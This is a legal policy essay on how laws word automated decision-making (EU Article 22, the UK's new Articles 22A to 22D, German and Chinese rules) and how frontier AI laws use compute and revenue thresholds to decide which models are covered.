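The UK had already gone further. After Brexit it kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22. In June 2021, a government taskforce led by the former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith recommended removing the article, arguing that it made routine automation with AI burdensome. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* eventually replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D.

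Under the new articles, a company may make most significant decisions by software alone without relying on an exception. The bank in Case B no longer has to show that automation is necessary, point to a law or ask for consent. It still needs a legal basis for using the applicant's data, but this can be its own legitimate interests. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

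Two restrictions remain. A company may not rely on "recognised legitimate interests" to make a solely automated significant decision. This new legal basis covers a short list of purposes, such as preventing crime, and does not require the company to weigh its interests against the person's. The second restriction applies when such a decision is based even partly on special categories of data, such as health, religion or trade union membership. The company then needs the person's explicit consent to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. Without that consent, it needs a substantial public interest, and the decision must also be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

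The second restriction could affect language models more than scorecards. A bureau that uses four variables can show that none of them concerns health or religion. The model in Case D reads bank statements, which may contain a union subscription, a donation to a church and payments to a clinic. If an agent like the one in Case E read the same statements and then refused the loan, the bank would have to show that these payments did not affect the decision. It could remove them and run the model again, but it would have to do so for each applicant whose statements contain them. It would be safest to filter out such payments before the agent reads the statements.

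Article 22C requires safeguards whenever a significant decision is solely automated. The company must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22's own list does not include the duty to give information. That duty could help the applicant in Case E, who never received a refusal, because the bank would have to tell her that it had made a decision, if closing her file counts as one.

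Article 22A refers to "meaningful" human involvement in the original decision, but Article 22C does not require the later human intervention to be meaningful. A bank might therefore argue that a quick look is enough when an applicant complains. That would make little sense, since an applicant cannot contest a refusal effectively if the reviewer merely repeats it, but the drafters could have prevented the argument by adding "meaningful" to Article 22C.

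### How the UK defines human involvement

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the company reached the decision by profiling. That helps the applicant in Case C, because the officer had a score in front of her when she decided. The Act does not specify how much profiling is too much, so it would again be impossible to tell the careful officer from the inattentive one without examining their work.

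The stakes are lower than in the EU, though, because a British bank with a token reviewer has failed to provide safeguards but has not broken a prohibition. The bank also has less reason to hire a token reviewer. Clicking through every application takes about 83 hours a year, more than twice the 37.5 hours needed for requested reviews. The token reviewer takes less time only if more than about 11 percent of refused applicants ask for a person. The calculation leaves out the work of informing people about decisions, which a bank can largely automate.

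The same Act sets different rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies. Their decisions are significant only if the effect is adverse, a limit that EU legislators removed from their own clause in 1995. They may also withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting public security, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement.

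For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The inattentive officer in Case C had that opportunity in every file, though she did not use it. Her role would therefore take an intelligence service's decision outside the rule, but it would not do the same for a bank's decision.

Ministers can adjust how the commercial rules apply without a new Act. Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State may specify by regulations cases in which human involvement is or is not meaningful, and effects that are or are not similarly significant. The regulations could provide that an officer who never opens the payslips is not meaningfully involved, or that checking one file in 200 is enough for certain small loans. The second rule would take Case E outside the safeguards. The Secretary of State may also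 add to the safeguards or specify measures that do not satisfy them, but may not use this power to amend Article 22C. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

This power could correct a problem much faster than is possible in the EU, where the meaning of "necessary" has been unsettled since 2016. It also makes the protection less stable, because a government can narrow the definition of a solely automated decision when an industry finds it inconvenient.

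The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. On 31 March, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on guidance for them, Erskine-Fox reports. *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes these changes and the looser rules on reusing data as together the most significant divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

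| Question | Article 22, strict reading | Article 22, loose reading | UK Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the bank in Case B automate its refusals? | Only with a law or valid consent | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, with safeguards |
| Can the bank in Case E let the agent decide? | Only with a law or valid consent | Yes, with safeguards, if no equally effective and less intrusive software exists | Yes, with safeguards |
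| What must the bank show to justify automation? | That a person could not reasonably decide | That scale or speed requires it | Nothing beyond a legal basis for using the data |
| What if health data influence the refusal? | Extra restrictions apply | Extra restrictions apply | Extra restrictions apply |

The condition about less intrusive software in Case E comes from the Omnibus drafts, though the 2018 guidelines also require companies to consider less intrusive methods.

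### Whether the clause failed

The UK's decision suggests that it thought the prohibition had failed. The prohibition had not prevented automated lending, and the Court of Justice did not give its first judgment on the clause until December 2023, 28 years after the directive introduced it across the EU. In the meantime, companies could choose the reading of "necessary" that suited them, and applicants rarely challenged it.

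Industry spent years trying to change the rule, which suggests that complying with it cost money. In the EU, the pressure grew after the court called Article 22 a prohibition in the SCHUFA case. The German government proposed a new exception soon afterwards, and the Commission proposed its rewrite less than two years later. The ruling had made the prohibition expensive for anyone who could not safely rely on an exception. It cannot explain the change in the UK, where the taskforce recommended repeal more than two years before the judgment. Uncertainty about the rule may have been enough to prompt change there, since a cautious company pays for legal advice and human reviewers even if the regulator never investigates it.

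Legislators also kept much of the old clause. The UK still applies its rules to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it kept the word "solely" but defined it. The Commission proposed to keep both conditions. The UK and the Commission wanted to change what happens once a decision meets them.

For many refused applicants, the change may make little difference. If their banks already relied on the loose reading, software was already making the decisions, and in the UK the bank must now tell them more about the decision. The larger loss is the ability to stop a system before it starts. Austria's data protection authority banned the AMS's job-seeker scores before they were fully introduced, partly because it found no exception that would permit automated decisions. Without a prohibition, an authority in the same position would have to rely on other data protection rules,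 or wait until the system had made its first decisions and then check whether people could obtain a proper review.

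## The three kinds of wording compared

The British reform dropped the general prohibition but kept "solely" and the effects test. Legal scholars have argued for decades about why some wording lasts, usually under the name "technology neutrality".

### What scholars expected of neutral wording

Reed (*Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, 2007) complained that people who recommended technology neutrality meant different things by it. Koops (*Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, 2006) thought that legislators should make laws less specific to particular technologies only as far as legal certainty allows. He also distinguished four possible aims of a neutral rule, summarised in Crootof and Ard's *Structuring Techlaw*: regulating effects, treating equivalent activities alike, not favouring one technique over a similar one, and reducing how often parliament has to revise the law.

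A phrase can serve one of these aims and not another. "Solely" favours no technique, because it applies to both a points table and a neural network. But it does not regulate effects, since it can lead the law to treat two identical refusals differently if only one was fully automated.

The usual argument for neutral wording is that technology changes faster than parliaments can act. An American surveillance law of 1978 treated calls carried by wire differently from calls carried by radio. Intelligence officials later complained that international calls had moved from satellites to fibre-optic cables, which made it legally much harder to listen to the same foreigner abroad. Congress dropped the distinction for surveillance of foreigners abroad in 2008. Critics disputed the officials' history, because cables had also carried many international calls in 1978. The argument about pace does hold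 for the automated decision clauses, though. "Automated processing" has covered every new system since the French bill of 1976, while a clause about points tables would have missed Cases B to E.

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) explains why neutral drafting can still fail. A law that sets a stopping distance for cars and lets manufacturers choose the brakes is better than one that requires a particular braking system. But it would be unfair to a car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Legislators could go further and require everyone to preserve human life, but manufacturers would not know how to apply that rule. She advises legislators to write laws around the highest-level goal that still works in practice.

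The drafters of the automated decision clauses faced the same choice. They feared that nobody would take responsibility for judging the applicant, and they wrote "automated" because in 1978 the obvious way for that to happen was for a computer to decide alone. In Case D, an officer signs a language model's page, and perhaps nobody has judged the applicant, though a person was present. A rule requiring someone to take responsibility would cover the officer, but a bank would find it nearly as vague as a duty to preserve life. California's list of what a reviewer must know and do falls between these two wordings.

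Neutral words can also depend on old assumptions. Crootof and Ard mention laws that require trucks to stop regularly so the driver can sleep, which make little sense for a truck that drives itself. "Decision" depended on the assumption that one organisation settles a matter at one moment, as the bank did in Case A. In Case B two companies contribute, and in Case E the refusal builds up over several emails. "The logic involved" depended on the assumption that somebody had written the logic down.

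Broad wording also gives power to whoever applies it. In 1994 the US Congress required telecommunications carriers to design systems that police could tap. The hearings dealt mostly with digital telephone networks, but the wording was general. In 2005 the communications regulator extended the duty to broadband internet providers, despite objections from libraries and universities. Similarly, EU legislators never voted on whether a credit bureau takes decisions under Article 22, and the Court of Justice settled that question in OQ's case. The ruling helped OQ, but the same broad wording could have let a court read "decision" narrowly.

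Crootof and Ard see a trade-off between flexibility and clarity. A ban on one model of rifle in a park is clear but narrow, whereas a ban on activities that might hurt others covers almost anything but is unclear to visitors. They add that neutral wording can be precise, as in a ban on noise above 50 decibels at night. None of the main automated decision clauses is worded this way. Legislators could have specified that refusing a loan of more than 1,000 euros always counts as a significant effect, and banks could have applied that rule without a lawyer. The rule would have produced some arbitrary results, because refusing 900 euros to a poor applicant can do more harm than refusing 5,000 to a rich one.

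### German scores, Chinese prices and an exception for AI

Paul Ohm, an American law professor whom Crootof and Ard quote, saw an advantage in specific wording. A law about telephones stops working when people move to the internet, so legislators have to examine the new technology before they regulate it. Paragraph 31 of the German data protection act is a good test of this argument because it specified methods in much more detail than Article 22 did.

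The paragraph applied from May 2018 until November 2026, and a nearly identical rule had applied since 2010. A company could use a score predicting someone's future behaviour when deciding on a contract only if a "scientifically recognised mathematical statistical method" showed that the underlying data mattered for the prediction. The score could not rest on addresses alone.

In 2010 a bank might have taken the phrase about method to mean regression, which statisticians had used for decades. But researchers went on to publish many studies of credit scoring with neural networks and other learned models, so a bank could soon call those methods recognised too, without any amendment to the phrase. The phrase was also useful in practice, because a bureau that wanted to include a variable such as shoe size had to show that it helped to predict repayment.

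The ban on scores from addresses alone was easy to avoid, for the same reason as "solely". Suppose a bureau's score starts at 1.5 for people in one street and −1.5 for people in another, and adds 0.01 for every year they have had a bank account. Someone in the second street who has had an account for 30 years scores −1.2, which means a 23 percent chance of repayment. Someone in the first street who opened an account yesterday gets 82 percent. The scores depend almost entirely on the street, but they don't rest on addresses alone. The new paragraph 37a closes this gap for the decisions it authorises, because it bans address data altogether.

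Paragraph 31 ended after the SCHUFA case raised doubts about whether EU law allowed it, not because of machine learning. The arrival of language models did not make legislators reconsider the paragraph's subject either, although Ohm's argument suggests it would. Paragraph 37a still refers to "probability values", which a model that writes a page recommending refusal does not produce. This may help applicants, because paragraph 37a is an exception to a prohibition. A German bank whose language model refuses people without producing a score cannot use it and has to find another exception. The prohibition still applies to new technology that the exception's narrow wording does not cover, whereas narrow wording in the prohibition itself would leave people unprotected.

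China's rule on prices concerns the result. Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, forbids companies that use automated decision-making to treat people unreasonably differently in prices and other terms of trade. Legislators were responding to platforms that charged loyal customers more than new ones. If the bank in Case E charges an applicant 11 percent interest instead of 6, her rate has to be compared with those of other customers. The higher rate would be reasonable if borrowers with her record default more often, but not if the agent raised it because her emails showed that she never compares offers.

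The rule avoids the problem of adding up small effects, because a customer who pays two euros too much does not have to show that this affected her seriously. It is less clear than it looks, since a court must decide whether each pricing policy is "unreasonable". It also depends partly on whether a person or a program sets the price, since a program that overcharges regular customers might break a data protection rule, while a shop assistant who does so from memory does not.

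Chinese courts did not always need the new data protection law. In July 2021, before it took effect, a court in Shaoxing ruled against the travel platform Ctrip, which had charged a regular customer 2,889 yuan for a hotel room that the hotel itself offered for about 1,378. The court treated this as consumer fraud and awarded her three times the difference. The result fits the argument of *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that general legal principles deal with new technology better than "bespoke but brittle rules", although the article praises the common law and the Chinese court applied a consumer statute. But general law worked because the customer could see both prices. A refused applicant such as OQ cannot see the formula, and without data protection law she would have had no obvious claim to an explanation.

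The EU's Digital Omnibus, by contrast, names a technology. The Commission proposed letting companies rely on their legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, where appropriate. It also proposed an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data, for data that remain in an AI system or its training material although the company does not need them. In the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), Latvia warned that an exception for a single technology could fragment the law. Spain accepted the exception but wanted strict conditions, including an impact assessment and regular checks that the safeguards work.

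Latvia's principle does not settle the matter, because neutrality does not require identical rules for everything. Bennett Moses accepts different treatment where there is a relevant difference, such as stricter limits on unsolicited faxes than on emails because their costs differ. A bank can delete a union subscription from a file in seconds, but to remove it from a trained model it may have to rebuild the model. The draft gives this real difference as a reason for the exception. No comparable difference explains the provision on legitimate interests, which companies can already invoke whatever technique they use.

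The sensitive data exception would still produce odd results. Suppose two banks keep old statements that contain union subscriptions. One trains a model on them, and the other's credit committee uses them to revise a points table. If the table is not an AI system, only the first bank can use the exception. Companies usually try to avoid the "AI system" label, which brings duties, but here they would have a reason to claim it.

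### Seven phrases and four tests

The table compares seven phrases on the tests of reach, clarity, resistance to avoidance and use. "Profile" refers to the condition in South Africa's section 71, and "self-learning" refers to France's 2018 rule on algorithms that can revise their own rules without supervision.

| Phrase | Reach | Clarity | Resistance to avoidance | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Automated processing" | Strong: it covers all five cases | Strong: a bank knows whether it used a computer | Strong: a bank would have to stop using computers | Weak: parties rarely need to argue about it |
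| "Solely" | Weak: it can miss officers who honestly defer to a score | Weak: Austrian bodies disagreed about one system | Mixed: courts reject token reviewers, but few refusals reach court | Strong: it decided the Amsterdam cases on closed accounts |
| "Decision" | Strong: since 2023 it can include a score | Weak: the answer depends on how the customer uses the score | Mixed: a bank that buys five scores may still avoid it | Strong: it produced years of German litigation |
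| "Profile" | Mixed: it leaves out refusals for a missing payslip | Weak: the Act does not define it | Mixed: a bank can hide the score, though a court may look behind the display | Weak: nobody appears to have enforced the section |
| "Legal or significant effects" | Mixed: it misses small harms to many people | Mixed: loans are fairly clear, but prices are not | Strong: a bank cannot make a refusal matter less | Mixed: courts usually decide on other points |
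| "Logic involved" | Strong: since 2025 it clearly requires an explanation of complex calculations | Mixed: a learned model can have several true explanations | Mixed: a bank can choose the reason that is hardest to contest | Strong: people request this information and sue over it |
| "Self-learning" | Weak: it misses large models that stay fixed after training | Mixed: an agent that keeps notes is a doubtful case | Weak: an agency can approve monthly updates | Weak: no prominent judgment has relied on it |

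"Automated processing" has the best results partly because it excludes hardly anyone. In 1978 it distinguished banks that used computers from banks that used clerks. Almost every lender now uses a computer, so nobody has a reason to dispute the phrase. The hard choices are now about "solely" and "decision", which is why those phrases have more litigation and lower marks for clarity.

The avoidance column gives the best support for purpose-based wording, since only the effects test does well there while also excluding many decisions. But the results in that column also depend on how much a phrase burdens the companies it covers. If avoiding "significant effects" became the easiest way out of Article 22, companies would probably split one price increase into twenty small ones.

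Another assessor could reasonably change several of these verdicts. "Solely" would do better on avoidance if the only evidence were the Amsterdam judgment, and worse if the only evidence were the number of applicants who never learn what the reviewer did.

### How old words acquired new meanings

Three of the strong verdicts for reach and use depend on court rulings from 2023 and 2025, so if the wording behind them lasted, it was in large part because of how judges read it. Before OQ's case, a credit bureau could plausibly say that it made no decisions, and before CK's case, a company could argue that "the logic involved" meant only a general description.

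A much older problem shows how much this depends on the court. In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court had to decide whether a dentist who tampered with his meter had stolen electricity, under a criminal code written with physical objects in mind. According to Leenes, a Dutch professor of regulation, the court looked at the purpose of the provision, which was to protect what people own. Electricity has value, people can control and transfer it, and it takes work to produce, so the court decided it deserved the same protection. In the 1890s Germany's highest court had refused to treat taking electricity as theft because electricity was not a "thing", so the German parliament passed a special law in 1900.

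The Netherlands and Germany both ended up punishing the theft of electricity, the Netherlands without new legislation and Germany with it. A Dutch defendant could fairly complain that nobody had warned him. The German approach was more predictable, and it worked because parliament acted quickly. Loan applicants could not have counted on such speed, since EU legislators took 21 years to replace the 1995 directive.

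Courts can extend some words to new technology more easily than others. "Decision" was vague enough for the Court of Justice to include a score without contradicting ordinary usage, with some help from recital 71. A court could not extend "probability value" to a page of prose without ignoring its plain meaning. "Automated processing" needed no reinterpretation, because a lawyer in 1978 who had never heard of a neural network would have recognised one as automated processing. Both "decision" and "automated processing" have lasted in Article 22, but only the durability of "automated processing" owes much to the drafters' foresight. OQ waited more than five years for the Court to settle that "decision" could include a score.

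### Old words with a changed effect

A phrase can also remain in the law after it has lost its effect. Crootof and Ard describe two treaties that subject submarines to the same rules as surface warships. The treaties still bind the states that joined them, but submarines could not operate as the rules assumed, and governments have had to find arguments for avoiding them.

Bennett Moses gives a closer parallel to "solely". Some American states once had laws under which farmers could claim for damage by wandering cattle only if they had built a proper fence. Fencing large areas was expensive, so the laws kept the land open for cattle. Barbed wire made fencing cheap, and the laws stopped having that effect although their wording had not changed.

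Language models may have weakened the word "solely" in a similar way. Individual written reasons used to be evidence of human involvement because they took effort to write. Case D shows that they have become easy to produce, as fences did, so a test that relies on them now protects fewer people.

A phrase can also become more useful without being changed. "Logic involved" protected few people while companies could keep their weights secret, but it became more useful in 2025. A phrase's age is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps applicants.

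### Whether Article 22 is a second-class right

Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, call Article 22 an "unenforceable second-class right" that has fared no better than the directive's clause. When they wrote, neither provision had been central to any case before the Court of Justice, and they found few national precedents. Thouvenin and colleagues knew of only three courts, one Austrian and two Dutch, that had said whether Article 22 was a prohibition, and none had explained its answer.

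The count is higher if it includes more than court rulings on Article 22 itself. Also in 2022, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, analysed more than 70 judgments, regulators' decisions and guidance documents on automated decision-making under the GDPR. Since then, the Court of Justice has decided OQ's and CK's cases, and Germany's highest civil court has ruled on four more. The provision is no longer dormant, but this is very little for a rule that covers credit, work and public benefits across a continent. The German parliament's committee expected 20,000 people a year to contest unfavourable scores.

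Fines are rarer than judgments. Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho 2.6 million euros in 2021, partly because the company lacked the safeguards that Article 22 requires for riders. It fined Foodinho another 5 million euros in 2024. Berlin's authority fined a bank 300,000 euros in 2023 because it would not properly explain an automatic refusal of a credit card. Hamburg's authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros in 2025 for similar failures.

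These four fines total about 8.4 million euros, and the Italian ones also covered other breaches. The list is probably incomplete, and fines depend on a company's turnover. Even so, Ireland's 2023 fine against Meta for sending personal data to the United States, at 1.2 billion euros, was about 143 times their total, so the description "second-class" is fair when judged by fines alone.

It is harder to say whether the wording or the enforcement is to blame. Staff shortages cannot fully explain the problem, because the same authorities enforce the rest of the GDPR. South Africa's regulator has issued notices under other parts of POPIA, but apparently none under section 71. Something about the automated decision clauses makes them harder to use than the rest of these laws.

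One possibility is that breaches are hard to see. A company must report a serious data leak to the authority, but nobody has to report that a reviewer clicked through 200 files in an hour. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that people have no right to learn about the human whose involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. An applicant can't complain about a token reviewer she has never heard of. If this is the main problem, replacing "solely" with better wording would make little difference unless the law also required companies to disclose how they reach decisions.

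Alternatively, unclear wording may have discouraged complaints. The text of Article 22 was the same before and after the SCHUFA ruling, but afterwards courts in Bamberg, Bayreuth, Nuremberg and Karlsruhe had to decide claims about scores. That suggests people had been waiting for someone to say what "decision" meant. But the ruling also brought publicity and lawyers looking for clients, which may also explain the claims.

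The new British duty to tell people about significant automated decisions may help separate the two explanations. If complaints rise, an important reason so few people complained before was probably that they didn't know about the decisions. If complaints don't rise, applicants may not think a complaint is worth the trouble.

Courts have also protected people from automated systems without deciding whether Article 22 applied. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that searched for possible benefit and tax fraud, because the legislation behind it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Lazcoz and de Hert report that the court did not decide whether SyRI met the GDPR's definition of an automated decision. But the court did take into account that a risk report significantly affected the person it concerned, which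 is the idea behind the effects test in Article 22.

### Article 22 as a duty to design better systems

Counting cases may be the wrong way to measure a rule that takes effect before anyone complains. On Djeffal's reading, Article 22 obliges an organisation to build protection for people into a system from the start, so a bank that complied would give applicants no grounds to sue. His example of this reading's flexibility is software that selects tax returns for checks. Explaining how the software chooses would help cheats avoid selection, and German tax law keeps the method secret. A tax office might protect people better through independent oversight than by explaining each selection.

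Lazcoz and de Hert reach a similar position from a more pessimistic starting point. They want human intervention to be part of an organisation's duty to show that it follows the law, instead of a right that individuals must enforce. Before introducing a system, the organisation would use an impact assessment to plan what human reviewers do, and would keep checking throughout the system's life whether the reviewers make any difference.

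The evidence that organisations respond in this way is mixed. The Austrian court that approved the job-seeker scores in 2025 relied mainly on design choices, but the employment service had written its guidelines before the courts explained what Article 22 required. The Foodinho case supports the design view even less, since the first fine did not prevent a second, larger one three years later.

The design reading creates a less clear duty than a plain prohibition would, because a bank cannot easily tell when it has protected all of an applicant's "rights and freedoms and legitimate interests". The Court of Justice made this reading more plausible when it called Article 22 a prohibition, but it has not endorsed a general duty of design.

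### How long it took to bring each clause up to date

Koops recommends combining general and concrete rules at several levels and evaluating them periodically. Bennett Moses similarly wants parliaments to set goals and leave the details to agencies, which can usually change an outdated rule sooner. These methods perform differently in the automated decision clauses.

| Wording | What brought it up to date | Time taken |
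|---|---|---|
| "Solely" in the GDPR | Regulators' guidelines, first adopted in October 2017 | About 18 months from the adoption of the GDPR |
| "Decision" | Court of Justice, December 2023 | 28 years from the directive |
| "Logic involved" | Court of Justice, February 2025 | 29 years from the directive |
| German rule on scoring | Amendment, November 2026 | Almost 3 years from the SCHUFA ruling |
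| UK version of Article 22 | New Act, in force for these rules from February 2026 | More than 4 years from the taskforce's report |
| French limits on automated decisions by public bodies | Amendment, 2018 | 40 years from the original Act |
| South Africa's section 71 | Nothing so far | 13 years and counting |

The table overstates how slow courts are compared with parliaments, because the starting points differ. A court can act only when someone brings a case, and nobody brought one about the word "decision" for most of those 28 years. The Court of Justice answered the Wiesbaden judges' question in 26 months, which is less time than either of the amendments that followed a specific event took.

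Guidelines were the quickest method, but they do not bind courts. Austria's Federal Administrative Court departed from the 2018 version nearly three years after its adoption, and a higher court did not correct this for another three years. It can therefore take much longer than the table suggests for everyone to follow a published interpretation.

Periodic evaluation, which Koops recommends, has achieved little here. The GDPR requires the Commission to report on the regulation every four years, but the Commission proposed no change to Article 22 in its 2020 and 2024 reports. It proposed one only in the Digital Omnibus. A scheduled review makes officials look at a law, but it doesn't give them a reason to reopen a compromise that took years to negotiate.

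British ministers can now follow Bennett Moses's recommendation by specifying in regulations which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. This route can be fast. Chinese regulators' rules on recommendation algorithms, which repeat the law's ban on unreasonable price differences in more detail, took effect in March 2022, four months after the law did.

The methods also benefit different applicants. When the Court of Justice interprets a provision, it clarifies what the provision has always meant, so the ruling normally applies to refusals before the judgment. New legislation usually applies only to later decisions, as the British rules do. Someone whom a bank refused in 2022 could therefore benefit from OQ's case, but not from the UK's 2026 duty to give information.

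South Africa has several of these tools but has hardly used them on section 71. The next scheduled opportunity to use them is the review of the banking and credit bureau codes, due in November 2027.

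## What the record suggests for frontier AI rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The EU, California and New York have passed laws for the companies that build these models, and each law needs a trigger, the condition that brings a model or a company under it. The trigger in Article 22 depends largely on the words "solely" and "decision", which produced most of the litigation. The frontier laws rely mainly on numerical thresholds, which are clearer, but a company may still be able to avoid them with a small change to its process.

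### The triggers in late 2026

The main number in frontier AI rules is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, although the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of weights, the size of the training data, benchmark results and how many businesses use the model. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

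The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a "frontier developer", but most of the duties apply only to those who, together with their affiliates, had more than 500 million dollars in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish a safety framework. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, frontier developers must also publish a report on each new model before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents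 within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Her amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same revenue threshold, but the RAISE Act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours.

Congress may override both state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards with duties that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators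 were working on a draft that would also override state laws but add a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models.

Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

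### One model above the threshold and two below it

Outsiders often estimate training computation as 6 × weights × tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

A company that trains a model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens would use an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both the EU's threshold and California's.

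The formula covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the model for completing tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning now uses more computation than pretraining on balance. A model called Beam, for example, used 6,144 chips for under four weeks of pretraining, then about 10,500 of them for four weeks of reinforcement learning. The formula would miss at least 63 percent of that chip time. Both laws count reinforcement learning, so the developer knows the true figure, but an outside estimate by a journalist or a rival could be far too low.

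The company now trains a smaller model, with 100 billion weights, on 10 trillion tokens, some of them generated by the large model. Developers call this distillation, and Lambert lists several recent model families that use a version of it. The formula gives 6 × 10^24 operations for this training run. Suppose the small model has all the capabilities that worried regulators in the large one.

Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the generation of synthetic training data toward a model's training compute. The large model needs about two operations per weight, or 2 × 10^12 operations, to write a token. Writing 1 trillion of the small model's training tokens adds 2 × 10^24 operations, which leaves the small model below the EU's threshold. Writing all 10 trillion adds 2 × 10^25, which puts it above the threshold. The two versions of the small model might be equally capable.

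A company can also have a model use more computation when it answers. Suppose a third model has 200 billion weights and was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations. It solves a hard programming problem in 5 percent of attempts, while the large model solves it in 60 percent. If the attempts are independent, the third model has a 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60 percent, chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the 18 attempts take about 7 × 10^16 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the training total. Neither law counts these operations, because they happen after training. The method works only if someone can recognise the right answer, for example by running the code.

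| Model | Training operations | EU threshold (10^25) | California threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| Distilled model, large model wrote a tenth of its text | 8 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Distilled model, large model wrote all of its text | 2.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Third model, with 18 attempts per question | 9.6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

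The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. That wording also depends on a specific technique, so a developer could dispute whether its method was distillation.

The threshold also becomes outdated even if no one tries to avoid it. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. A model trained with just under 10^25 operations in 2027 will therefore probably be more capable than one trained with just over that number in 2024, when the AI Act became law.

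### Compute, revenue, capability and harm

The four tests that earlier sections applied to the phrases of Article 22 also work for these triggers, with one change to the test for avoidance. A trigger resists avoidance if a company cannot escape it without making the model less capable, because a developer that builds a weaker model to stay below the threshold has done what the legislators wanted.

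| Trigger or duty | Reach | Clarity | Resistance to avoidance | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Mixed: it misses distilled models and extra work at answer time | Strong: a developer knows what it ran, although synthetic data complicates the count | Mixed: the escape routes need technical skill | Decides who has duties in the EU and California |
| Revenue threshold | Weak: it misses well-funded companies with few sales | Strong: accountants already produce the figure | Strong: affiliates count too | Decides who must publish a framework in California |
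| Capability | Strong: it does not matter how the developer built the model | Weak: test results are often ambiguous | Mixed: the developer usually runs the tests | Companies use it in their own frameworks |
| Harm | Strong: it names no technique | Mixed: clear afterwards, uncertain beforehand | Mixed: the developer makes the forecast | Untested |
| Duty to publish and follow a safety framework | Mixed: it covers what the company chose to write | Mixed: it depends on the company's drafting | Weak: a company can write vague promises | Less than a year old |
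| Duty to report incidents | Mixed: it begins after something has gone wrong | Strong on deadlines | Mixed: a company may not notice or admit an incident | Less than a year old |

A company's revenue shows whether it can afford the duties, but it is a poor measure of the danger its models pose. In California, a start-up that raises 5 billion dollars from investors, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has 40 million dollars in annual revenue must report incidents but does not need a safety framework. The law uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that goes from 400 million dollars in 2025 to 4 billion in 2026 does not become a large developer until January 2027.

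A capability trigger seems the natural replacement for a compute threshold because it covers all three invented models if they can do the same things, but capability is hard to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a typical test for help with biological weapons, in which novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps with and without the model. Suppose 4 of 40 novices succeed without it and 10 of 40 with it. The difference is 15 percentage points, give or take about 16, so the company could plausibly report a worrying increase or no clear effect. A bigger trial would narrow that range, but it would take longer, and the company wants to release the model.

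Benchmarks are cheaper, but they become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent by 2023. Scores then levelled off near a ceiling of about 93 percent, because around 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. A law written in 2021 to cover models scoring at least 85 percent would have applied to one or two models in 2023 and to nearly every serious model now.

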